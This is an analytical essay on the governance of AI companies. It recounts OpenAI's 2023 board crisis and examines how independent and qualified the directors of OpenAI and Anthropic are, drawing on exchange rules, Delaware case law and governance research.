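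Altman wrote to colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and he thought criticism from a director could do the company real damage. Toner replied that the criticism was in an academic paper. Altman's worry was reasonable, since an investigator might well conclude that a director who complains in public knows of something worse. Even Sutskever, who later voted with Toner, said that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had once supported removing her. But OpenAI had chosen a policy researcher whose job was to publish judgements about AI companies. It could have agreed with her in advance on how she would write about OpenAI, but there is no sign that it did.

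The way Altman tried to remove Toner did more harm than the paper. He spoke to directors separately and, according to several people who talked to Bloomberg for *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), gave some of them the impression that the others already wanted Toner to resign. One of these people said Altman had quoted McCauley as saying "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection.

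Sutskever had meanwhile been telling the three outsiders about his own complaints, and they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

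### From dismissal to return

On the afternoon of Friday 17 November, Sutskever read Altman a statement on a video call. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors also removed Brockman from the board without inviting him to the meeting, and he resigned as president. They made Murati interim chief executive, having told her the night before, and gave Microsoft about a minute's warning.

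Hours later, senior executives confronted the directors on another call. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors they were endangering the company and violating their responsibilities. Toner answered that the board's mission was to make sure AI benefited humanity, and that the company's destruction could be consistent with that mission. She may well have been right about a nonprofit director's duty, but she was speaking to people whose careers and savings depended on the company, and the directors needed them to stay.

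By Sunday Murati was among the executives pressing for Altman's return. According to *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, led the talks between the factions. The directors had agreed in principle to resign but refused to do so formally, and were vetting possible successors. Sutskever later recalled that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He opposed it and remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not know which side had suggested it, and the idea was soon dropped because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

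The talks with Altman failed late on Sunday. The directors named Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, to run the company, and Microsoft hired Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

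Besides loyalty, employees had a financial motive for wanting Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been planning a deal that would let staff sell some of their shares. It put the deal on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned online summary of an investigation that the New Yorker published in April 2026.

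The two sides reached an agreement late on 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive, without a board seat at first, and the directors would be Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### Who counted as neutral

Altman wanted the directors to leave and to issue a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but they refused to give him the statement. They also pushed for D'Angelo to stay, partly because they wanted someone on the board who would remember what had happened, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg. The staff wanted Taylor on the board, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI employees wanted Bret Taylor to join a new board* (2023). On Monday, when the talks seemed to have failed, they no longer expected to get him.

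Microsoft's preferences became public in May 2026, when lawyers showed a court the text messages Altman had exchanged with its executives on the day of the agreement, and GeekWire published the names. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a games executive who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella testified that he had opposed both because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Microsoft's executives were warmer towards Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, and Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix, and Nadella himself proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation.

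Microsoft thus considered a director neutral if the person had no ties to its rivals. This test ruled out Greene, who had run one of the few companies that supplied computing power on the scale OpenAI needed, and who could have judged Microsoft's terms better than most people. The test did not cover ties to Microsoft itself or a candidate's views on AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a safety background, Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

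That evening Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and too risky. Altman was also unenthusiastic but said he would accept Summers to save the company. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and chaired Twitter's board when it held Musk to his agreement to buy the company in 2022, so he had already led a board through a fight with a powerful man. Summers, an economist who resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and then helped to negotiate his return. All three had a stake or history in the dispute, if only because each owed his seat to the settlement. But both sides could accept them, which is what neutrality meant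 in practice in a negotiation that had to finish within days. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. The board was legally free to ignore them, but it is hard to believe that it had much choice in practice, since Microsoft had just offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff.

The directors got some of what they wanted. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and the outgoing directors obtained an inquiry into the events. Microsoft became a board observer and gave up that position in July 2024.

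### The WilmerHale review and the directors of March 2024

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that they had dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons. It also found that they had moved too fast, without notifying important stakeholders, inquiring fully or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that they had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

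The summary leaves out what Altman did. A reader cannot tell whether the firm thought he had misled the directors, or only that they believed he had. It is also unclear how much more WilmerHale wrote down. *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, another summary of the New Yorker's investigation, says that the firm produced no written report and only briefed board members orally. If that is right, directors who join OpenAI today cannot read the evidence about the most serious dispute its board has had. The firm also reported to a committee of two men whose appointments Altman had approved. When asked in 2025 whether he had any reason to doubt their independence, Sutskever said no.

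After the review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in November; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and later became an executive at OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) cited their experience of leading global organisations and "navigating complex regulatory environments" but did not mention AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's safety staff at the time, testified that the directors who joined after the dispute had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

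OpenAI also adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline was needed because employees had been afraid to approach the old directors in case Altman found out, according to one person who spoke to Bloomberg.

### Four accounts of the same events

Most of the later evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Jurors watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May and heard from Toner and McCauley the next day. Altman testified on 12 May.

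| Person | When | On Altman's conduct | On the board's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Post in 2023, interview in 2024 | He explained problems away for years, and lied to directors to push her out | The directors did not want to slow OpenAI's work |
| Tasha McCauley | Recorded testimony, 2026 | He resisted oversight, lied and caused repeated crises | The nonprofit structure worked only if management kept the board informed |
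| Ilya Sutskever | Deposition, 2025 | He lied and set executives against one another | The process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced |
| Sam Altman | Email and spokespeople in 2023, post in 2024 | Toner's paper endangered the company, and he recalled his talks with directors differently | He should have handled the dispute with more grace |

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever agree that the directors stopped believing what Altman told them. All three voted to dismiss him and have reason to defend that decision, but Murati, who then backed his return, supports part of their account. She testified that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she added that her complaint was about chaos, not safety. Altman's position is less clear. Bloomberg reported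 that during the talks he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, but his spokesperson disputed the account of those conversations.

The dispute bore on safety, although WilmerHale's summary suggests otherwise and Toner said much the same when she denied wanting to slow the company down. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on the chief executive's word. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved one. She has also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter.

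No court has decided who was right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that the jury did not rule on the merits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

### What the directors lacked

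No shareholder could remove the directors, and even the law firm that criticised their methods found that they were legally entitled to dismiss Altman. But they did not control what OpenAI needed to operate, above all its researchers, who could resign, and its computing power, which came from Microsoft.

The outside directors' lack of independent information was a much greater weakness. They depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company, and the best evidence against him came through Sutskever, who had got most of it from Murati. Sutskever's memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether they had done so, and he had not spoken to those people himself because it "didn't occur to me". The memo also accused Altman of misrepresenting whether a new model needed a safety review. Sutskever later admitted that he had known this only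 secondhand, and called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". A director who had chaired an audit committee would probably have insisted on that investigation, and might have hired lawyers to carry it out quietly before anyone voted.

McCauley and D'Angelo had run companies, but neither had handled a crisis at a business as large and prominent as OpenAI. Toner and Sutskever had careers in research. Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He was not a neutral judge, but Sutskever also blamed inexperience "in board matters".

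The directors had few allies when they removed Altman. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and agreed to become chief executive, and the directors seem to have taken this as a sign that she would support them. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nobody had prepared Microsoft, whose help the new chief executive would need on the first morning. The directors had good reason to keep the plan secret, since Altman might have organised against it, but secrecy also prevented them from finding out how little support they had.

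Finally, the directors had no explanation ready. Their public statement gave no example of what Altman had concealed, and they later resisted his proposed apology because they feared people would take one incident for the whole reason. While they stayed silent, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Shear, whom the directors had appointed, also denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. When employees had to choose on Monday between Altman and the directors, they had no concrete reason to choose the directors.

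### Would other directors have done better?

The board was more independent of Altman and the investors than most company boards are of their chief executives and investors, but calling it independent but unskilled overstates its neutrality. Toner was voting on a man who had just tried to remove her, and D'Angelo's company competed with some of OpenAI's products. Sutskever, who cast the decisive fourth vote, was an employee with shares, and OpenAI had reduced his responsibilities the month before. If the directors had filled one of the empty seats with another independent person, they might not have needed his vote, and his change of mind would have mattered less.

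The failures of preparation fit this reading better. Someone with more oversight skill would have recognised them in advance, even without any knowledge of AI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, made a similar argument at the trial. He said a board could not accept unreliable information from its chief executive, and when OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI, he replied that he did not need to. He was judging facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume, but the principle does not depend on them.

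The other reading is that no choice of directors could have prevailed against the employees and investors. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft was ready to hire them, and a share sale depended on Altman's return. A board of experienced chief executives would have faced the same threats. Yet the staff decided without seeing a case against Altman, after executives had told them there was no wrongdoing, and some senior people had complained about him in private. Even at their weakest, the directors won concessions. If they had checked their evidence, secured a successor who agreed to stay, and spent a few days talking with Microsoft, they could probably have obtained stricter reporting rules or a slower, negotiated departure. It is much more doubtful that they could have kept Altman out against his will, and a single case cannot settle the question.

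Different directors might also have avoided the fight. Sutskever waited until enough of Altman's friends had left the board, which suggests that the nine members of early 2023 would not have dismissed Altman. The mature and well-connected people Nadella had in mind might not have done so either. They would have spared OpenAI the crisis but would still have depended on Altman to tell them which safety reviews its models had passed.

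## How neutral are directors who count as independent?

In the talks that ended OpenAI's 2023 crisis, a neutral director meant someone both sides would accept. Stock exchanges need a definition that works without negotiation, so they set tests, several of them numerical. A director who passes is formally independent and counts towards the majority of independent directors that a listed company normally needs. The tests mainly concern payments between the company and the director or the director's close relatives or employer. Neutrality is much broader, because a director can also favour one side out of friendship, ambition or conviction.

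### What the exchanges count

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) both leave a general judgement about independence to the board. Nasdaq doesn't count a director as independent if the board thinks they have a relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. The NYSE requires the board to find that a director has no "material relationship" with the company. On both exchanges, certain ties rule a director out whatever the board thinks.

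| Tie | Nasdaq | NYSE |
|---|---|---|
| The director worked for the company, or a close relative was an executive there | Within the past three years | Within the past three years |
| The company paid the director or a close relative, apart from fees for board work | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years | The same |
| The company does business with another organisation | The director or a close relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive there, and payments in this or any of the past three fiscal years exceeded 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more | The director has any job there, or a close relative is an executive, and payments in any of the past three fiscal years exceeded 2% of that organisation's revenue or $1 million, whichever is more |
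| The director worked on the company's outside audit | Within the past three years | Within the past three years |

These limits seldom attract attention. Nasdaq's limit on personal payments was $100,000 until 2008. The American stock market regulator, the SEC (2008), received no comments when it published the proposal to raise the limit to $120,000.

The business test matters most to AI companies, and the two exchanges apply it very differently. Suppose a bank pays $900 million a year to an AI company with $20 billion in revenue, and the bank's finance chief joins the AI company's board. Nasdaq sets the limit at 5% of the recipient's revenue, which here is $1 billion, so the director passes. The NYSE sets it at 2% of the bank's own revenue, so the director fails unless the bank takes in at least $45 billion a year. If the bank instead sent the head of its AI team, who is not an executive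 officer, Nasdaq's numerical limit would not apply however much the bank paid, but the NYSE's could still rule the director out.

The AI company's board must still make the general judgement about independence, and it would have reason to hesitate here. Management would be very reluctant to upset a customer worth 4.5% of its revenue, and the bank would not want the company to withdraw a model that the bank's own products relied on.

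Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). They therefore averaged about 5% each, which is Nasdaq's limit for a customer whose executive serves as an independent director. Revenue for the nine months was about $33 billion, based on the prospectus figure for the first half and the third-quarter figure in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A customer could have spent $1.6 billion in that time without exceeding 5%. In 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion, the limit was about $230 million. As an AI company's revenue grows, a customer can spend more before its executives fail Nasdaq's test.

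The figures do not cover several kinds of tie. The NYSE's business test considers only a director's current employer, so a director who leaves a supplier can pass it the next day. The NYSE does not treat donations to tax-exempt organisations as payments, although companies must disclose large gifts to a charity that an independent director runs. Nasdaq does count donations if the director is an executive of the charity. Neither exchange sets a figure for competition, but section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, restricts people from serving as directors or officers of two competing companies.

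Owning shares does not disqualify a director either. The NYSE explains that "the concern is independence from management", and a large shareholder may have good reason to resist managers who waste money. The rule makes sense if the board's only task is to protect shareholders from management. But an AI company's board may also have to protect other people from a decision that suits both managers and shareholders, and the independence tests do not address that conflict.

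Fees for board work do not count against a director's independence, however large they are. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, made about $280 million by selling some of the stock options she had received as a director, and called the money "life-changing". Tesla classed her as independent. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, cited the money among her reasons for finding that Tesla's directors had not bargained independently over Elon Musk's pay. The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package in December 2025 because it thought cancelling it was the wrong remedy, but did not decide whether the directors had bargained independently.

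### Friends and colleagues

Delaware's judges do consider ties that involve no payment, though only after somebody sues. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders of the software company Oracle accused its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares on inside information. Ellison had sold about $900 million worth. Oracle's board asked two new directors, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, to decide whether the company should pursue the case. Both were tenured professors at Stanford University and had no business ties to the accused. They wrote a 1,110-page report that recommended dropping the case.

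Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, refused to let the two professors end the lawsuit. One of the accused, Michael Boskin, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, had given the university millions of dollars, partly through a family foundation. Ellison had also given money through a foundation and had discussed much larger gifts. The professors could not have lost their jobs for recommending a lawsuit, but Strine thought that people also act out of friendship, gratitude and concern for what colleagues will think of them. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote. He ruled against the professors because they had to prove their independence and had not removed his doubts, not because he found them biased. In 2004, after seeing the evidence on the trades, he ruled for the defendants, so the professors had probably been right about the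 case.

The result depends heavily on who has to prove what. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a shareholder had to show that directors could not judge Martha Stewart fairly. Stewart held 94% of the votes in her media company, and she and the directors moved in the same social circles and went to the same weddings. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this kind of friendship was not enough. It has since accepted more specific evidence, such as a director's co-ownership of a private plane with the controlling shareholder of the games company Zynga. In the Blue Bell case, the director who owed his career to the chief executive's family had once voted against letting the chief executive also chair the board. Strine replied that voting to sue him was a different matter.

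In March 2025 Delaware's legislature amended section 144 of the Delaware Code, which governs deals in which a director or controlling holder has an interest, to add the presumption in favour of directors who pass the exchange tests. Under the amended section, a nomination by someone with an interest in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against the director. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the changes in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026. A shareholder who challenges a deal between a listed AI company and its founder must now first overcome the company board's own finding that the directors are independent. The older cases still seem to apply when the question is whether directors can fairly decide on a lawsuit. But releasing a model is not a deal with an insider, so a court would normally examine the directors' friendships only if the release harmed the company and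 its shareholders sued.

The Oracle case is more useful than the exchange tests for judging ties among people in AI, many of whom share employers, funders and convictions. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that when Anthropic's trust was new, at least two of its trustees had connections to effective altruism, a movement to which Anthropic's leaders were also close. Neil Shah, who now chairs the trust, used to be a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. A Delaware court would almost certainly not treat that connection alone as disqualifying, and nothing public suggests that it has influenced Shah. But Anthropic's description of its trustees as "financially disinterested" does not cover ties of this kind.

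### Do independent directors behave differently?

Research on the effects of board independence mostly covers ordinary listed companies. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) compared the make-up of more than 900 large American boards in 1991 with the companies' profits, sales and share returns between 1985 and 1995. Companies that had done badly tended to add independent directors, but their results did not then improve, and companies with more independent boards did no better than others.

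It is hard to measure the value of independent directors because a board's make-up and a company's fortunes affect each other. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen (2010) avoided this problem in *The Value of Independent Directors* by studying directors who died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. A director may resign because trouble is coming, but a sudden death is unrelated to the state of the business. The change in the share price therefore shows roughly what investors thought the director was worth, compared with a likely replacement. After the sudden death of an independent director, the price fell by 0.85% on average. The size of the fall varied with how independent the director really was, the make-up of the rest of the board and the director's role on it.

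These two findings are compatible. Shareholders can value individual independent directors even if raising their share of the board does not benefit the average company, especially if some directors who count as independent are not independent in practice.

There is good evidence for that last possibility. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) looked for what directors of very large American companies had in common with the chief executive, such as a university, military service or a home region. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when Hwang and Kim stopped counting directors with several such ties as independent. Boards that were independent by both definitions paid chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

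In *Co-opted Boards*, Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014) used a simpler sign of loyalty, which was whether a director had joined after the chief executive took office. The larger the share of such directors, the higher the chief executive's pay and the less the chief executive's job depended on performance. Formally independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved as though they were not independent. The share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted how well a board monitored the chief executive better than the share of all independent directors did.

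All of Sam Altman's fellow directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board, except Adam D'Angelo, joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. At Anthropic, every other director joined after Dario Amodei, who has led the company since its founding, so the measure cannot distinguish between directors there. It also assumes that a chief executive influences whom the board recruits. Anthropic's trust exists to remove that influence, and it chose three of the four outside directors. Nobody has shown whether directors chosen this way challenge a chief executive more readily, because there are too few of them to study.

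Some companies seem to look for sympathy when they recruit directors. In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy studied bank analysts who had joined the board of a company they covered, and who could all count as independent directors. Their earlier opinions were on record because they had published advice on whether to buy companies' shares. Of their recommendations, 82% were to buy, compared with 57% for other analysts. They had also been relatively poor at their jobs, so their insight does not explain the appointments well.

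The companies that appointed these former analysts were more likely to have a manager on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic's committee also includes a manager, Daniela Amodei, under an exemption for controlled companies. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). So a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic has given its management an exemption that usually benefits dominant owners. The study does not show that managers on nominating committees cause bad appointments, and former analysts are a small and unusual sample, but it gives a reason to watch whom Anthropic's committee agrees to for the seventh seat.

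### What a share price leaves out

None of this research measured harm to people outside the company. Such harm lowers a share price only if investors expect the company to lose money from it through damages, fines or lost customers.

Releasing a model might add $5 billion to a company's value but carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. If the company could pay at most $100 billion of that before failing, the risk of an accident would cost shareholders $1 billion on average, so they would still gain $4 billion from the release. Everyone else would lose $19 billion on average. A director who persuaded the board to cancel the release would benefit the world overall but lower the share price. If she then died suddenly and investors expected her successor to be more willing to approve such releases, the price would rise. In a study like Nguyen and Nielsen's, that rise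 would count as evidence that shareholders were better off without her.

Share-price studies can therefore show that independent directors protect investors from managers, which is some evidence that they do their job, but not that they protect anyone from investors. The studies also provide no evidence about OpenAI, whose shares are not publicly traded.

The research on pay and dismissal is more relevant to AI companies because it measures whether directors will stand up to a chief executive, which a safety dispute also requires. In these studies, though, the trigger was poor financial results. Research on misconduct is more relevant still. Mark Beasley (1996) compared 75 American companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that had not, and found that the companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors. Having an audit committee made no significant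 difference. However, the victims of accounting fraud are mostly investors, so the outside directors were still protecting the people who elect them.

### Directors whose firms have a stake

Vas Narasimhan, one of the trust's choices for Anthropic's board, is also an investor in the company. A company that he and his wife own bought Anthropic preferred shares for $9,999,614, Financial Express reported from the prospectus. These became 169,770 ordinary shares, worth about $19 million at the opening price when trading began in November. He also runs Novartis, and Anthropic is moving towards the drug industry. It bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up, for $400 million in stock in the month he joined the board, and has set up its own molecular biology laboratory.

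The case against him is that he has invested in Anthropic and his main job is at a company that could become its customer, partner or competitor. If the board debated whether to restrict what a model can do in biology, Novartis might gain from a looser rule. The exchange tests would not stop him from voting, because they allow his investment and Novartis would have to buy more than $1 billion of Anthropic's services a year to reach Nasdaq's limit.

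Anthropic points to his record in drug development, which Daniela Amodei stressed when he joined, according to Financial Express. The investment is also modest for him, since Novartis paid him about 19 million Swiss francs for 2024. On balance, this defense is good enough for most decisions. It is weakest on biology, where he has the most expertise and the greatest conflict of interest, and Anthropic could disclose when he steps aside from those decisions.

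Anthropic now gives all its outside directors a smaller stake of this kind. Financial Express reported that from 2027 each will receive stock worth $325,000 a year on top of $100,000 in cash, and that Shah gets a fixed annual fee for chairing the trust. The directors the trustees choose become shareholders, although the trustees have no shares.

Yasmin Razavi has a much larger interest. Her firm, Spark Capital, invested in Anthropic, and her success there is measured by the value of the shares. Investors on boards have both the motive and the skill to question management about money, which is the usual argument for including them. But that wouldn't reassure someone worried about an early release, because Spark would share in the profits. Anthropic was stricter with its largest business partners, Amazon and Google, neither of which has a seat. Both invest in the company, sell it computing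 power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

A stock exchange's independence test would not have ruled them out over supplier payments. Amazon's revenue in 2025 was about $717 billion, so an Amazon executive would fail Nasdaq's 5% test on Anthropic's payments only if those payments exceeded $35 billion in a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the first half of 2026.

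The two bankers who joined OpenAI's board most recently lead companies that are its customers. Robin Vince's BNY announced a multi-year agreement to use OpenAI's models in 2025, and David Vélez's Nubank also uses them. Both companies probably spend far too little to reach any limit set by independence rules, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that customers notice faults in its products. The chairman, Bret Taylor, has closer ties. He co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents built on models from OpenAI and others, and OpenAI has its own products in that market.

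A director with a conflict of interest normally recuses himself, leaving the room while the others discuss the matter and vote. That works for a contract between OpenAI and Sierra, but it works badly for deciding how fast OpenAI should release models, because the decision affects every company that builds on them and a chairman cannot recuse himself from the board's main business.

### The same people on two boards

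The OpenAI Foundation's strongest power over OpenAI Group is its right to dismiss the Group's directors. Since most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the Group, they would have to dismiss themselves. The two organisations can also have opposing interests, for example over whether the Foundation should let the Group dilute its stake. Delaware's courts have long been wary of directors in this position. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of both a parent company and its subsidiary used the subsidiary's information to work out what the parent could afford to pay for the subsidiary's remaining shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held that serving two companies does not lessen the duty owed to either.

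OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The Foundation is supposed to control the business, and directors who attend the Group's meetings learn what is happening there. A wholly separate Foundation board would depend on reports from the people it was supervising, as the directors of 2023 did. The restructuring terms also require the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

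However, it is hard to check whether directors keep a promise about what they will consider, and a person cannot easily set aside the commercial worries of one meeting at the next. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained one structural safeguard, under which Zico Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the Group's. He therefore gets the information without owing anything to the Group's investors. If several more directors had the same arrangement, the Foundation would keep most of the benefit of overlapping boards and have enough members who could judge the Group's directors without judging themselves.

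### From overseer to executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's trust in early 2026. Kahn reported that he left it in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Narasimhan had joined the board in April, so Cuéllar probably helped choose a director who supervises the management he now works for.

Stock exchange rules make a former employee wait three years before counting as independent. Neither exchange makes an independent director wait before taking a job with management, and the exchanges do not test trustees' independence at all. Trustees who hope for such a job may avoid annoying the people who could offer it, without being dishonest or even aware of it. Trustees at Anthropic serve one-year terms and receive no shares, while its executives have received stock worth many millions, so an offer from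 the company could be very tempting.

In Anthropic's favour, Cuéllar gave up his seat when he took the job, and trustees should not have to give up working in the industry for life. No public evidence shows that he discussed the job while he was still making decisions as a trustee. He had also spent years in public life before he joined, and an official who has dealt with governments is a natural choice for global affairs. But outsiders cannot find out when the conversations about the job began, and the trust should be able to tell them, because its value lies in its independence from management.

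Similarly, a little over a year after Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board, the company announced that she would run its applications business. A rule for auditors would suit both companies. Since 2002, an American accounting firm has had to stop auditing a company if a member of its audit team became that company's chief executive or finance chief within the previous year. A trust could bar its members from joining management for a year after they leave, or at least require them to step aside as soon as either party raises the possibility of a job.

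### Balancing one side against another

If nobody is free of opinions, a company can choose people who disagree with one another. Google tried something like this on 26 March 2019, when it announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss the ethics of its AI work. The council included academics who study privacy, robotics and ethics; William Burns, a former American diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

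James's views on transgender people and immigration angered many Google employees, and more than 2,000 signed a petition for her removal. Her defenders inside the company argued that the council needed diversity of thought. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. On 4 April, nine days after announcing it, Google closed the council, which had never met.

The council was an advisory body, so Google could have ignored its recommendations, and its members had little reason to endure a public fight. Directors would have had votes and legal duties, and might have been more willing to stay. But anyone who balances a board must also first decide which disagreement matters. Google was balancing American political views, but many of the objections concerned the treatment of particular people, which employees did not regard as a matter for debate. A board balanced between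 Democrats and Republicans could still be unanimous that AI should advance as fast as possible. The OpenAI settlement of 2023 balanced Altman's supporters against the directors who had dismissed him, and produced a board with nobody from AI safety.

Balancing a board between sides also makes agreement harder, because directors chosen to represent a side have supporters who will notice if they compromise. Even without formal sides, OpenAI's 2023 directors could not agree on new board members. Balance works better when directors hold different views but do not owe their seats to anyone who could punish them for changing their minds.

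### Can a director be too neutral?

Paul Christiano would do badly on any strict test of neutrality. He is a former employee of OpenAI and a former trustee of its closest rival, has held a government job in AI safety, and is publicly identified with the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He would still pass the exchange tests, because he left OpenAI's staff more than three years ago, and those tests would not distinguish him from Vince, who has spent his career in banks. But Christiano also learned how to judge a safety test through his past work.

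Few people know enough about AI to oversee a company that develops it, and most of them have worked for an AI developer, own shares in one, accept its research grants or have close friends there. A company that rules out all such ties will end up with directors from other fields. Anthropic's trust has moved in that direction. Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI, wrote that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kahn reported that Daniela Amodei praised the newest trustee, the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That is a good quality for judging evidence, but Stubbs will need help knowing which evidence to ask for.

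Directors' motives are a separate problem. In his 2019 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, Warren Buffett complained that companies treat a director who badly needs the fees as independent, but doubt the independence of one whose fortune is tied to the company. He preferred directors who had bought shares with their own savings, because they would care about the result. By Buffett's standard, Narasimhan's purchase counts in his favour.

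Buffett was writing about shareholders' money, where a director's own interest can match her duty. She cannot buy a matching interest in the safety of people outside the company. If she opposes a profitable release, she risks her colleagues' goodwill and future invitations to other boards, and she gains nothing if she is right, because the accident will not have happened. People who accept those risks usually do so because of a conviction about the danger that they formed before joining the board. That conviction is an ideological stake, and a nominating committee looking for neutral candidates might well hold it against them. Ruling out candidates on that basis would have excluded both Christiano and Helen Toner.

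## How much does a board need to know about AI?

A board that avoids everyone with ties to the AI industry has to learn about the company's models from the people it supervises. Suppose management reports that a model is safe to release. A director who can't judge the report will probably accept it, because a refusal would look arbitrary and she wouldn't know what further work to ask for. Her vote then adds nothing to management's decision, even if everyone involved is honest.

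A director is less likely to be stuck in this way if the information she needs is easy to get, or if she knew the subject before she joined. Economists have tested both ideas, but they judged boards by profits, share prices and accounts, not safety.

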